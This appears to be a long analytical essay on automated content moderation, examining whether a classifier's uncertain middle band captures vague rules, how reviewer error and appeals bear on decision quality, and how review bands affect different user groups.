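| All 1,000 | 105 | 91 |

An average over all posts is therefore weak evidence about the middle band, where cases like the school message and the slap post are probably more common. Meta's 98% figure also doesn't settle the disagreement over languages, because a system can cover a language and still judge posts in it badly.

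EFF objects to more than the early faults of automated moderation. In July 2026 it described mistakes about language, culture and identity as a predictable result of automating such judgements on a large scale. In a second EFF article, *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, York and McSherry (2026) add that these mistakes disproportionately affect journalists, activists and artists, among others. They quote the scholar Rachel Griffin's view that perfectly accurate moderation is "intrinsically impossible". If she is right, better models will reduce the number of disputed decisions, but somebody will still need to hear the remaining disputes.

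EFF does not want to keep every reviewer in place, and it acknowledges that automation can spare people from looking at horrific material, work that is often poorly paid and seriously harms their mental health. Groups that ask for attention to context do not always want lighter moderation. CyberWell, which monitors antisemitism online, asks for attention to context in its comment to the Oversight Board on language models, but it also complains of inconsistent enforcement against accounts that have large audiences and repeatedly spread hatred.

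York and McSherry expect companies to keep using automation, but argue that they should let it identify or remove content only when they have sufficiently high confidence in its accuracy, whether or not people check the results. They also say users should have an accessible way to get help. A company could apply the accuracy condition to each rule separately. Meta's tests may justify automating decisions about sexual solicitation. But the five examples in its March plan concern scams, impersonation, sexual solicitation, a stolen account and a fake shop, and none involves satire, a threat or a complaint about a minister.

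## Does the band follow vague rules or uncertain classifiers?

Better AI models can empty the middle band only if posts are there because the current models are poor. If a post is there because the rule is vague, a better model may leave it in the band or score it confidently on one side. An operator cannot tell from the score why a post is in the band, but can find out by trying different remedies.

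### A test by remedy

More training data or a better model reduces classifier uncertainty, and more context reduces ambiguity in a request, but only a ruling or a rule change settles vagueness in the policy. These remedies affect the three posts that scored 0.6 differently.

| Post | Better model or more data | More context | Ruling or new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I could murder a curry" | Settles it | Adds nothing for readers who know the phrase | Unnecessary |
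| "See you after school tomorrow" | Little help, because the words fit both readings | Settles it | Settles it only by treating all such messages alike |
| "Someone should slap that minister" | Predicts what annotators will say | Leaves it open | Settles it |

The order of the remedies matters because a ruling can end any dispute, including one that vagueness didn't cause. A senior moderator could settle a dispute over the curry joke by ruling it harmless, but that would not show that the word "threat" was vague. The operator should count a case as vague only if people who know the language and the facts still disagree or hesitate.

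Context can sometimes substitute for training data. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) gave 13 language models 194 English prompts about slang and events from after July 2024, which most of the models' training data did not cover. Short notes explaining the new terms raised the models' F1 score by 0.06 on average, while irrelevant notes made little difference. A note that "I could murder a curry" means "I am hungry" might therefore let a classifier judge the curry post correctly without retraining. The school message is different because the pupils' earlier messages help with only one conversation, while the note would help with every later use of the phrase.

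Earlier research supports choosing the remedy according to the kind of doubt. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Chen and Zhang that measured how unsure individual annotators were and how much they disagreed with each other. Context reduced individual doubt and deliberation reduced disagreement, but treating every item the same way tended to improve one at the expense of the other. The paper also cites Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, who asked people whether one sentence follows from another. On many examples, people still disagreed when the researchers collected more judgements and supplied more context.

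### Vague cases and confident models

Vague and clear cases can both get scores near the middle or far from it, because vagueness depends on the rule and the score depends on the model.

| | Confident model | Unsure model |
|---|---|---|
| Clear case | A detailed death threat, scored 0.99 | The curry joke, scored 0.6 |
| Vague case | The slap post, scored 0.97 after annotators followed a convention | The slap post, scored 0.6 |

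The school message counts as a clear case here, since the rule gives a definite answer once a moderator has read the earlier messages.

The slap post could get its confident score if annotators, tired of arguing, agreed to mark every call to hit an identifiable person as a threat. The next model, trained on thousands of these consistent labels, would score the post 0.97, and software would now block it without review. The published rule would still ban only "threats of violence", so users who read it could not tell whether the post is allowed. If the platform published the convention, it would be changing the rule, and the case would no longer be vague.

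Researchers who build datasets also have to turn disputes into single labels. For *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two annotators independently labelled posts from Bluesky. They disagreed on 163 posts that Bluesky had moderated and 120 that the paper calls "near-moderated", and a third annotator decided all 283. Most of the disputes were about rudeness, intolerance or threats. Training a model only on the final labels would discard the evidence that these posts were harder to label than the rest.

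Yadav's audit may include vague cases that the model scored confidently. The model gave 0.96 to "Thank you for clearly demonstrating your lack of a functioning brain", which 59% of raters called toxic. If the other 41% read the comment and the definition carefully, then the case was disputed and a middle band would have missed it.

### Edges that move while the rule stays the same

The main argument against treating the band as the set of vague cases is that its edges move for reasons unrelated to the rule's meaning. When a review becomes more expensive, the slap post can go from human review to an automatic block, as in the cost example under the first view. A long queue, a shortage of reviewers or a new model can have the same effect, though none of these changes what "threat" means.

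Yadav's main example shows how far the band can be from the disputed cases. A missed violation costs 5, a wrongful removal 1 and a review 0.5, so by the formulas from the first view, the band runs from 0.1 to 0.5. If the scores match the share of raters who call a comment toxic, a comment at 45% goes to a reviewer and one at 55% is removed automatically, although raters are equally divided about both. At 50%, automatic removal has an expected cost of 0.5, the same as a review, so reviewing the most disputed comments saves nothing. When Yadav used estimated human disagreement to choose comments for review, the costs were about the same as with a random choice.

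Enforcement might change what a word means, but only through a long run of consistent decisions. If a platform blocked every slap post for ten years, its users might come to understand "threat" as including those posts. A change in wages, by contrast, can move the band overnight.

A better reply is that the band may still contain many vague cases even if its edges depend on something else. Similarly, a hospital refers fewer patients when its specialists are on holiday, but most of those it refers may still be seriously ill.

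To test this, an operator would need a random sample of posts from the whole range of scores, including posts that software decided alone. Several trained raters would read each post with its context and the written rule, and discuss any disagreement. The operator could then calculate what share of posts in the band are vague and what share of all vague posts fall in the band. Suppose two platforms each have the 10,000 invented posts from the first section, with 900 in the band, and 30% of those 900 are vague.

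| | Vague posts in the band | Vague posts outside it | Share of vague posts that the band contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform A | 270 of 900 | 91 of 9,100 (1%) | 75% |
| Platform B | 270 of 900 | 455 of 9,100 (5%) | 37% |

An operator who sampled only the review queue could not tell these platforms apart.

### How well scores find disputed posts

No study has collected quite this data, but Yadav's comes close. Suppose we pair a comment from the quarter on which raters disagreed most with one from the rest. The cheap model was less confident about the disputed comment in only 46% of such pairs, slightly below the 50% expected by chance. A band based on its confidence would contain no more disputed comments than a random sample of the same size.

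Specialised toxicity classifiers did better. On a smaller set of 435 comments, the figure was 75% for Google's Perspective and 77% for one version of Detoxify, an open-source classifier, compared with 56% for the cheap model. Both specialised classifiers had trained on the same collection of comments, which probably helped. Another version of Detoxify, trained on different comments, reached 65%. Whether the band contains an unusual number of disputed posts therefore depends partly on the classifier.

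Yadav also got more information from the cheap model by having it answer six narrower questions about each comment, such as whether the comment was obscene, insulting or threatening. The average uncertainty of these answers picked out the disputed comment in 75% of pairs, but in only 52% on hate speech from another platform. The questions apparently have to match what people disagree about.

Raters' disagreement is an imperfect measure of vagueness in any case, since some raters make mistakes.

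*Knowing When to Escalate* tries to separate different kinds of disagreement by comparing reasons as well as verdicts. Its system runs the same language model on each comment five times, instructing it to focus each time on a different concern: harm, context, community norms, free expression or the law. If the five answers give similar reasons but opposite verdicts, the paper treats this as a possible sign of a conflict of values, which a better model would not remove. If the reasons differ too, the model may have understood the comment in different ways.

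On 1,000 comments, this method's results correlated at 0.41 with disagreement among human annotators, compared with 0.34 for a measure of how evenly the five verdicts split. The reasons therefore add some information, but the method still accounts for only about 17% of the variation in human disagreement. The five answers also come from one model, so they share its gaps in knowledge. If the model did not know the curry phrase, all five answers might describe the same imaginary threat and still give different verdicts.

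### A probability without a true label

A 60% chance of a violation makes sense only if the post either breaks the rule or does not, and the rule may not settle whether the slap post does. *The Gray Area* (2026), a study of disagreement among Reddit moderators, notes that much computational research avoids this problem by assuming a single authoritative label.

One solution is to treat the score as a forecast of the reviewer's verdict, but the forecast then depends on who the reviewers are. If the platform moved the work to stricter reviewers, the correct score might rise to 0.8 without any change in the post or the rule.

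Another option is to treat the score as a degree, so that the slap post is 60% of the way from clearly harmless to clearly a threat. This is different from a 60% chance of being a threat. If 100 posts each have a 60% chance of being a real death threat, about 60 people are in danger, but if each post is 60% of the way to being a threat, perhaps nobody is.

Yadav treats the reviewer's verdict as an exercise of authority that need not uncover any objective truth. On this reading, blocking the slap post cannot be a factual error, though it can be unfair, for example if the platform leaves up the same words about another minister.

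### Williamson's objection

In *Vagueness* (1994), the philosopher Timothy Williamson defends epistemicism, the view that vague words have sharp limits that we cannot know. On this view, a man becomes tall at an exact height, and the slap post either is a threat or is not, so the rule gives an answer even if we cannot know it.

His argument is partly about logic. Suppose it is neither true nor false that the post is a threat. Since it is not true, the post is not a threat. But since it is also not false, it is not the case that the post is not a threat, which contradicts the first conclusion. Philosophers who believe that some cases have no answer can avoid the contradiction only by revising either standard logic or a very natural assumption about truth.

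Williamson also explains why we cannot find the limits. A word's limit depends on how people use the word, and a small change in use would move the limit. Someone who guesses correctly about a case very close to the limit would have guessed the same if the limit had been slightly different, so the guess is lucky and does not count as knowledge. Similarly, a spectator in a full stadium can know that there are more than 10,000 people there without knowing the exact number.

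If Williamson is right, vagueness is a kind of ignorance, as are classifier uncertainty and request ambiguity. The slap post then has a true label, and it makes sense to talk about the probability that it is a violation.

But the remedies still differ. A better model cannot find the hidden limit of "threat", because it learns from people who do not know the limit either, and further facts about the retired teacher do not help. A ruling gives the platform's rule a new limit without discovering the old one. The operator therefore has the same reasons as before to distinguish the three posts, though blocking the slap post may now be a real mistake that no appeal or audit could detect.

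Many philosophers doubt that ordinary use fixes such exact limits. Exact limits seem even less likely for a term in a platform's rules, whose meaning may depend on a page of guidelines and the habits of a few thousand moderators.

### Abstention and suspended judgement

A person who cannot settle a question can suspend judgement, neither believing nor disbelieving an answer. Schuster asks whether a classifier that abstains does something similar. She distinguishes outlier abstention, where an item is too unlike the training data (such as a cat shown to a classifier of dog breeds), from ambiguity abstention, where an item resembles more than one class.

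Philosophers draw a related distinction between reasons to suspend judgement. Sometimes people have a positive reason to do so, as when a cup's colour is on the border between blue and green. More often, they suspend judgement because they lack a decisive reason for either answer. Schuster matches outlier abstention with the first case and ambiguity abstention with the second.

This makes it hard to find vagueness by looking at the middle band. Vagueness is a standard example of a positive reason to suspend judgement, but a classifier that scores the slap post 0.6 abstains because the evidence conflicts. It treats a blue-green cup, which is a borderline case of blue, the same way as a blue cup seen in bad light.

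Schuster calls the two kinds of reject option from the first section "attached" and "merged". The middle band is an attached system. Schuster argues that this is not suspended judgement, because the classifier has already classified the post as a threat or not, and the threshold tests a separate question, whether that classification is certain enough. In a merged system, the classifier learns abstaining as one of its outputs, so abstaining is a response to the original question of whether the post is a threat.

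A merged system can learn to abstain in two ways. Engineers can give it a small loss each time it abstains, which Schuster compares to a person thinking that the question has an answer but the evidence is too weak. Or people can label some training examples "abstain", which is closer to deciding that the question has no definite answer.

The moving-edges argument also applies to merged systems that assign a loss to abstaining, since they abstain more often when engineers lower that loss. Hand-labelled abstention does not depend on such a loss, so it is the better candidate for marking vague cases. Schuster objects that such labelling is slow and that people often cannot predict which items will be hard for a machine to classify. The second objection is weaker here, because people are well placed to notice when a word only partly fits.

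She also describes an experiment by Thulasidasan and colleagues that suggests a way to find vague cases without such labels. They randomly changed the labels on all the monkey pictures in a training set and penalized the classifier for abstaining. It learned to abstain on monkeys, and a heat map showed that it was responding to typical monkey features. A moderation classifier might likewise learn to abstain on calls to slap politicians if annotators had labelled them inconsistently. But it would learn the same thing whether the labels were inconsistent because the rule was vague or because the annotators were careless.

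*HumblePRM* (Reddy, Yang and Zhai, 2026) trains models to abstain for the right reason. In one example, a user asks for advice about a photograph of unlabelled capsules, which could be vitamins or something dangerous. In the paper's test on unclear images, a response counts as correct only if the model declines because it cannot tell what the image shows. Confident refusals and confident advice both count as mistakes. The training considerably increased correct abstentions. This is evidence about missing information rather than vague rules, because a look at the packaging would settle what the capsules are.

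### Why annotators disagree

Oesterling and colleagues studied why people disagreed about whether a chatbot's replies were safe. They used a dataset in which 123 people had each rated the same 350 conversations, for a total of 43,050 ratings. They fitted each person's ratings with a short set of rules, such as "unsafe if the user raises a harmful topic and the chatbot asks a follow-up question". They did the same with experts' ratings, then looked for rules that appeared in the person's set but not in the experts'.

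They had first checked the method on AI annotators with known differences. They told one to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, and the fitted rules correctly showed the difference.

Some human annotators marked safe replies as unsafe because the user had written something harmful. The instructions were to judge only the reply, so Oesterling and colleagues treat this as an operational failure that clearer instructions could fix. Other annotators objected when the chatbot changed the subject without challenging a harmful statement, or when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The policy did not specify whether such replies were acceptable, so these are cases of unclear policy. The researchers also found differences between demographic groups, which they interpret as differences in values.

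These examples are persuasive, but the fitted rules show only how annotators differ, and the researchers have to infer why. Someone who marks a change of subject as unsafe may have found the policy unclear, or may have understood it and disagreed. The researchers could apply the remedy test here too, by rewriting the policy and asking the same people to rate the same conversations again. Any disagreement that disappeared would probably have been about the wording.

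Dong and colleagues provide a measure that would suit such an experiment. Raters say whether a policy permits each of several cases and, separately, whether the policy prohibits each one. If a share x of the combined verdicts on a case is "permitted", the disagreement on that case is 4x(1 − x), which is 0 if the verdicts all agree and 1 if they are evenly split. The policy's score is the average disagreement over all the cases.

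Suppose 60% of verdicts permit the slap post under the rule "no threats of violence". The disagreement is 4 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.96. The platform then bans "calls to strike an identifiable person, even as a joke", and only 5% of verdicts still permit the post. The disagreement falls to 4 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.19.

A score of 1 can mean that half the raters are sure the policy permits the case and half are sure it does not, or that none of them can decide. The formula can separate these two sources of disagreement, but a vague rule could produce either. Dong and colleagues also used language models to invent cases and simulate raters, which is much cheaper than asking people. The simulated scores correlated substantially with those from human raters, but the researchers tested this only on university speech rules.

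### Whether safety judges follow the rule

A language model's uncertainty about whether content is safe can reveal a vague rule only if the model is applying that rule. To test whether models apply the rules they are given, Alloula and colleagues kept the prompts the same and changed the policy. Under one altered policy, any mention of self-harm was safe and any sexual content was unsafe. Under another, any mention of a risky subject was unsafe, even in neutral information.

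On 779 prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, the new policies should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts, but the 13 models changed only about 5% on average. Leaving out the original policy made almost no difference to their accuracy. The models seem to have relied mostly on a standard of safety learned in training.

The models could follow unusual rules. When the policy said that only ball sports were unsafe, most models judged all the sports examples correctly. They also followed the altered policies more than twice as well when Alloula and colleagues replaced the labels "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2", so the word "safe" itself appears to have been part of the problem.

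These results seem to conflict with those of Weng and colleagues, who changed 32% to 71% of verdicts by switching from a strict to a lenient policy, but the two experiments gave models different instructions. Weng and colleagues' lenient policy kept the usual list of risks and only required a clearer violation, and their sample deliberately included many borderline cases. Alloula and colleagues asked models to call things safe that they had been trained to call unsafe, and vice versa. A model may well follow a general instruction to be lenient but ignore one that contradicts its training.

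Weng and colleagues also tested whether unstable verdicts are a sign of unclear cases. Human annotators had labelled part of the material under both a strict and a lenient standard, and the researchers counted a case as clear if the two labels matched. They then reworded the policy without changing its meaning. The rewording changed 2.7% to 6.5% of verdicts on clear cases beyond the models' normal random variation, compared with 1.1% to 7.6% on all cases. An operator who sent unstable verdicts to reviewers would therefore send them many clear cases. Across all cases, rewording had no effect beyond random variation on a larger model, GPT-5.6-sol, so this problem may shrink as models improve.

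*CoPE* describes a way to train a model to rely more on the written policy. The training data gives the same post different labels under contradictory policies, so the model can get the labels right only by using the policy. The method works only if the policies are clear. Under a vague ban on offensive content, the model can fall back on what people generally find offensive. A vague rule can therefore lead to confident scores, and an operator who reviews only the middle band may never notice that the rule needs rewriting.

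## Does human review settle borderline cases?

In 2024 the Oversight Board ruled on a video of a speech in Pakistan's parliament. Meta's software had flagged the video 45 times as a possible breach of the rule on violence and incitement. Two reviewers reached opposite verdicts, and a team of policy and subject experts then decided that the video broke no rule. The Board agreed with the experts.

Human reviewers reached a decision at every stage of this case. Whether they were finding the right answer or choosing one depends on why the case was doubtful.

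### Finding an answer and making one

A reviewer who knows British slang can correct the classifier on the curry joke, and one who reads the pupils' earlier messages can probably tell whether the school message is a threat. Both cases had a right answer before the review, and a careless reviewer could miss it.

The reviewer has to decide whether the word "threat" covers the slap post. The rule left that question open, so the reviewer's decision creates an answer.

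Platforms give this power to few of their reviewers. According to *CoPE*, companies mostly bar frontline reviewers from using discretion and write their instructions as black-and-white codes so that different people reach the same verdict. Escalation and policy teams can consider what the platform wants from a rule, but they work too slowly to handle more than a tiny fraction of decisions. If the code does not cover the slap post and nobody escalates it, a frontline reviewer still has to allow or remove it, and a colleague may make the opposite decision.

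A platform could let reviewers report that the rule gives no answer. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a benchmark for AI moderation, labels a case "underdetermined" if the rules do not lead to a single outcome. Two experts who had not helped settle the labels scored between 83.5 and 92.5 out of 100 on the benchmark's tasks, which include spotting such cases. People can therefore probably recognise many underdetermined cases.

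### The cost rule when reviewers make mistakes

The thresholds in the first view were set on the assumption that reviewers are always right. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) describes later work that also models the reviewer. In *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) give a version of the rule that adds the expected cost of the reviewer's mistakes to the cost of the review.

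Take the earlier costs of 10 for a missed violation and 4 for a wrongful block, with a review costing 0.5. Suppose reviewers get 10% of violations and 10% of harmless posts wrong. For a post that breaks the rule with probability p:

1. The reviewer misses a violation with probability 0.1 × p. At a cost of 10, this adds p.
2. The reviewer blocks a harmless post with probability 0.1 × (1 − p). At a cost of 4, this adds 0.4 × (1 − p).
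3. The full cost of a review is 0.5 + p + 0.4 × (1 − p), or 0.9 + 0.6p.
4. Allowing the post costs 10p, so review is cheaper if 9.4p is more than 0.9, which means p above about 0.10.
5. Blocking it costs 4 − 4p, so review is cheaper if 4.6p is less than 3.1, which means p below about 0.67.

The same steps give the band for other error rates.

| Reviewers' error rate | Allow below | Block above | A post scored 0.6 |
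|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.05 | 0.875 | Review |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.67 | Review |
| 20% | 0.15 | 0.52 | Block |
| 30% | 0.21 | 0.40 | Block |
| More than 41% | 0.286 | 0.286 | Block |

The upper threshold moves much further than the lower one. Near the top of the band, review is worthwhile only if it is reliable, because it risks a miss to avoid a wrongful block, which is the less serious error.

### When mistakes cluster in the band

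The error rate in this calculation must be the rate on the posts that reviewers receive. Suppose a company tests its reviewers on a mixture of 80% easy posts and 20% hard ones. If they misjudge 5% of the easy posts and 30% of the hard ones, their overall error rate is 10%. But if the middle band contains only hard posts, the right figure is 30%.

For a post scored 0.6, the company would expect a review to cost 1.26, compared with 1.60 for an automatic block, but the review's true cost is 2.78. The reviewers would make the company's decisions worse, even though they would score 90% accuracy on its own test.

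HIIG's *Inside content moderation* (2025) notes that the cases left for human moderators are often the most complex and distressing. Better software may make this worse by taking easy posts out of the queue. Reviewers' error rates would then rise even if they were as skilled as before.

Yu and colleagues prove that human review improves accuracy only if the reviewers are right more often than the software on the same items. They tested this with software that predicts when the Columbia River will be too warm for salmon. The software's own predictions were right for roughly 93% of the days it referred to reviewers, so reviewers with 90% accuracy made the combined system less accurate, while reviewers with 95% accuracy made it more accurate.

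Less accurate reviewers can still be worth paying if their mistakes do less harm. In the same example, Yu and colleagues set the cost of missing a dangerously warm day at 100 times the cost of a review, and the cost of a false alarm at three times. If the software estimates a 3% chance of danger, calling the day safe has an expected cost of 3 reviews. Sending it to a reviewer who is wrong 10% of the time has an expected cost of about 1.6, because nearly all their mistakes would be false alarms. Both calculations assume that reviewers are equally likely to err on dangerous and safe days. In moderation, a reviewer who doesn't know a new slur might miss most of the posts that use it and make few other mistakes.

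### How often reviewers are wrong

Platforms rarely publish reviewers' error rates. In his 2018 note on Facebook's moderation, Zuckerberg wrote that its review teams were wrong in more than one in ten cases for some types of content. They were checking more than two million items a day, so an error rate of 10% overall would have meant more than 200,000 mistakes daily. He attributed the vast majority of Facebook's mistakes to the difficulty of enforcing nuanced policies, and few to disagreement about what the policies should be.

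That figure is eight years old, and it measures reviewers against Facebook's own reading of its rules. If the company had decided the slap post was a threat, a reviewer who allowed it would count as wrong, even though the published rule didn't make clear whether it was one.

Researchers measure agreement between reviewers more often than error, but the rate of disagreement gives a minimum for the error rate. When two reviewers give opposite verdicts on a post that has a right answer, exactly one of them is wrong. If they disagree on 20% of such posts, their average error rate is at least 10%. It could be much higher, because they may also agree on the wrong answer.

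Kappa, the usual measure of agreement, is 0 if people agree no more often than chance and 1 if they always agree. The native speakers who labelled tweets for *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* reached 0.50. For *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, two researchers judged whether 4,000 Bluesky posts were safe and reached 0.81. But a quarter of the posts came from organisations such as news media and government bodies, and none of those posts was harmful.

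In the same study, agreement was much lower on a harder selection of posts, which two AI models had labeled differently. Two researchers judged which model had made the better decision, and could also answer "both" or "neither". Their kappa was 0.27. When one model had called a post rude and the other had called it safe, the researchers gave the same answer in only 40% of cases. They were answering a different question from before, and they did not see the surrounding conversations. Still, a review queue is more like this selection than like the full set of 4,000.

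### Disputes between moderators

*The Gray Area* examines 4.3 million moderation actions in 24 Reddit communities, most of them political or controversial. In about one case in seven, at least two moderators (human or bot) made opposite decisions about the same content.

Many of these disputes were routine corrections. In one, a filter for racist words removed a comment that began "fellow europoor here", and a person restored it. The study's figures on how often this happens are hard to reconcile. By one count, 87% of disputes started with a bot and ended with a person, but by another, 54% of the disputed actions belonged to cases that involved no bot.

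The final decision was harder to predict from the text when human moderators disagreed with each other than when a bot was involved. Llama 70B, the best of six language models at this task, scored 0.51 on disputes between human moderators and 0.59 on cases involving a bot. Random guessing would score about 0.5.

When one human moderator reversed another's decision, the one who reversed it had on average 51 days more experience as a moderator. The study interprets this as experts correcting less competent colleagues. But it treats the last decision as the correct one, so the finding may show only that senior moderators tend to make the final decision. The 51-day difference is also small among moderators whose start dates span 13 years.

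*Factors That Matter* (Mahlow, 2026) reviews research on how people and software decide together, and identifies 14 factors that influence whether human involvement is meaningful. Researchers and companies use "human in the loop" for very different arrangements, so the fact that a person looked at a post is weak evidence that the decision was sound.

### Why appeals give a minimum

The European Commission reports that platforms reversed 30% of contested decisions, but the share of all decisions that were wrong may be very different. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly. Users appeal 40 of the wrongful removals and 60 of the others, and the platform decides every appeal correctly. It reverses 40% of the contested removals, although only 10% of all removals were wrong. Dividing the 40 reversals by all 1,000 removals gives 4%, which is too low because users never appealed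 most of the wrongful removals.

That 4% is still useful as a minimum. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a theoretical paper from Meta, prove that correct reversals can never outnumber wrongful removals, whoever chooses to appeal. In their example, a platform promises that at most 3% of its removals will be wrong, then makes a million removals and reverses 47,000. If all those reversals were correct, at least 4.7% of the removals were wrong and the platform broke its promise. Even if up to 36% of the reversals were mistaken, it would still have broken it.

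A low number of reversals doesn't support a similar conclusion. The platform may make few mistakes, users may not bother to appeal, or the staff who handle appeals may reject nearly all of them. A company that granted fewer appeals would look better even if its moderation hadn't improved.

User reports give a similar limit for missed violations. If the platform removes at most a million violating posts on its own and another 140,000 only after users complain, it caught at most 88% of violations by itself.

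A reversal counts as an admitted error only if the second reviewer had the same evidence and applied the same standard. Restoring the curry joke would meet this condition. But if a pupil appeals the removal of the school message and supplies the earlier conversation, the second reviewer is making a new decision based on different evidence. If the platform restores the slap post, "error" means a departure from the reading of the rule that the company treats as authoritative. Agarwal and colleagues state explicitly that they use this standard and that it does not establish any external truth.

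The original reviewer and the appeal reviewer also share a rulebook, training and software. If they misread the rule in the same way, the appeal reviewer will uphold the mistake and the minimum will be too low.

An outside body is less exposed to this problem. The Digital Services Act lets users take disputes to independent organisations such as Appeals Centre Europe, which hears complaints about content that platforms left up as well as content they removed (Appeals Centre Europe, *Transparency Report*, 2026). It received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026 (Davies, 2026). Agarwal and colleagues cite the Commission's finding that such bodies overturned platforms' decisions in 52% of the cases they closed in the first half of 2025. This shows that outside reviewers reject many decisions that platforms defend, but it doesn't measure how often platforms are wrong overall, because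 users choose which disputes to bring.

### When more votes help

If three reviewers are each wrong 10% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. A platform can save money by asking two reviewers and calling a third only if the first two disagree, which takes 2.18 reviews per post on average.

Having three reviewers vote on a post instead of using one may still cost too much. For the post scored 0.6, the two extra reviews cut the error rate from 10% to 2.8%, which saves about 0.55 in expected harm, but they cost 0.59. With these figures, one reviewer is slightly better value than three. The extra reviews would be worthwhile if mistakes did more harm or reviews cost less.

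Shared mistakes reduce the benefit much further. Suppose a flawed training guide makes every reviewer misjudge the same 8% of posts, and independent slips bring each person's error rate to 10%. A majority of three would then be wrong about 8.1% of the time, so adding two reviewers would remove less than a fifth of the errors. On posts where each reviewer is more likely to be wrong than right, voting increases the error rate. If each has a 60% chance of error, the majority has a 65% chance.

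*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) compared reviewers' labels at Pinterest with those of the company's policy experts. In two policy areas, the majority vote of three people had an F1 score about three points higher than a single reviewer's. A panel of three AI models also did better than a typical single model, closing most of the gap between that model and one human reviewer. The models differed considerably in how many violations they caught, so voting could correct some of their individual mistakes.

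On the slap post, a larger panel instead shows more reliably how moderators as a group read the word "threat", and its verdicts will be more consistent. That is fairer to users, whose outcomes would otherwise depend on which reviewer they got. But if the rule leaves the case open, the panel has still not discovered a correct answer that was already there. Two moderators, one after the other, judged the Threads reply telling Japan's prime minister to "drop dead" to be a violation, but the Oversight Board disagreed with their reading of the phrase.

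### AI as a second opinion

An AI model could supply a cheap second vote, but that vote may be least informative where people most want help. In *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, Davidson (2026) asked 1,854 Americans which of two invented posts, shown in pairs, was more likely to break a hate speech policy. Six AI models that reason in writing before answering judged the same pairs. When both posts contained the same slur, people took 31% longer to choose, and the models wrote 51% to 306% more reasoning.

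People and models therefore found the same kinds of cases hard, and they often chose differently on them. On the fifth of pairs that a model reasoned about most, it matched the human choice 51% to 63% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% expected by chance. On the fifth it reasoned about least, it matched 75% to 95% of the time. None of the pairs had a correct answer, so the low agreement doesn't show that either side was wrong.

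Davidson suggests using the length of a model's reasoning to pick cases for human review. This should work better for types of post than for single decisions, because the correlation between reasoning length and people's response times was between 0.85 and 0.93 when pairs were grouped by the slurs they contained, but below 0.2 for individual pairs.

Models may also overlook the same rules. The Bluesky study asked two models to cite which rules in a 177-rule policy supported their decisions. One never cited 50% of the rules and the other never cited 48%. If these gaps were unrelated, both models would have left about 24% of the rules uncited, but they both left 40% uncited. Some of those rules may not have applied to any post in the test, so this is only weak evidence that a second model would overlook what the first did.

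An AI opinion can also mislead the person who sees it. Papenmeier, Hienert and colleagues (2023), in *Know What Not To Know*, asked 108 people whether short phrases came from descriptions of a laptop or a jacket. Some phrases were ambiguous, such as "quality is most important to me no matter what brand", but each had a correct answer because the researchers knew which product its writer was describing.

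| Suggestion shown with ambiguous phrases | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Correct suggestion | 76% |
| No suggestion | 69% |
| Wrong suggestion | 42% |

On these figures, the software's suggestions would do more good than harm only if it were right about at least 79% of ambiguous phrases. Many participants did not notice the effect; 56% of those who saw wrong suggestions said the suggestions had not influenced them. The participants were paid volunteers with no training in moderation, so professionals might be better at resisting wrong suggestions. A platform that wants an independent second opinion should still hide the software's verdict until the reviewer has decided.

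### Turning decisions into rules

Platforms such as Meta train classifiers on reviewers' decisions, so one reviewer's quick decision about the slap post can affect many later posts. If nobody records that the rule was unclear, that decision enters the training data as if it were a fact about the post.

Pinterest separates such cases as part of a system that estimates how often users see content that breaks its rules. When widely viewed items keep appearing among the apparent violations, experts sort them into three groups. If the policy is ambiguous, the company clarifies it. If the items represent a new threat, it passes them to the enforcement and monitoring teams. If the AI has made a mistake, it adds the correction to the AI's test examples and instructions. Dobi and colleagues report that the AI's false alarms are rarely harmless content and are typically close to the policy's limit.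 The system measures violations rather than removing posts, but a platform could sort its review queue the same way.

A platform can also use past decisions as precedents. In the Bluesky study, the best model scored an F1 of 0.59 when it learned from typical past decisions and 0.60 when it read the written policy. When the researchers instead gave models the past decisions most similar to each new post, performance fell sharply because the models flagged too much content, especially as rude.

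The choice of precedents may explain this. All the similar examples were posts that Bluesky had labelled as violations, while the safe examples came from the accounts of established organisations. None of the examples was a rude-sounding reply that a moderator had read and decided to allow. A platform that records its removals but not the borderline posts it left up would give its reviewers and its software the same one-sided precedents.

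## Does the band treat groups differently?

Suppose two groups of users, A and B, each write 1,000 posts. A classifier labels 95% of A's posts correctly but only 80% of B's. The platform then adds a middle band, sending posts that fall below a confidence threshold to reviewers, and uses the same threshold for both groups.

| | Group A | Group B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors without a band | 50 | 200 | 250 |
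| Accuracy without a band | 95% | 80% | 87.5% |
| Posts the classifier still decides | 900 | 700 | 1,600 |
| Errors among those posts | 18 | 126 | 144 |
| Accuracy on those posts | 98% | 82% | 91% |

Overall accuracy rises by 3.5 points, but the gap between the groups grows from 15 points to 16. The band catches 64% of A's errors but only 37% of B's, although B has three times as many posts waiting for review.

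The band's effect on B depends on how accurate the reviewers are. If they are always right, the band lowers B's error rate from 20% to 12.6% and A's from 5% to 1.8%, so the gap narrows to about 11 points. If they misjudge 30% of the posts they receive, A's error rate still falls slightly, to 4.8%, but B's rises to 21.6%.

### Why confident errors never reach review

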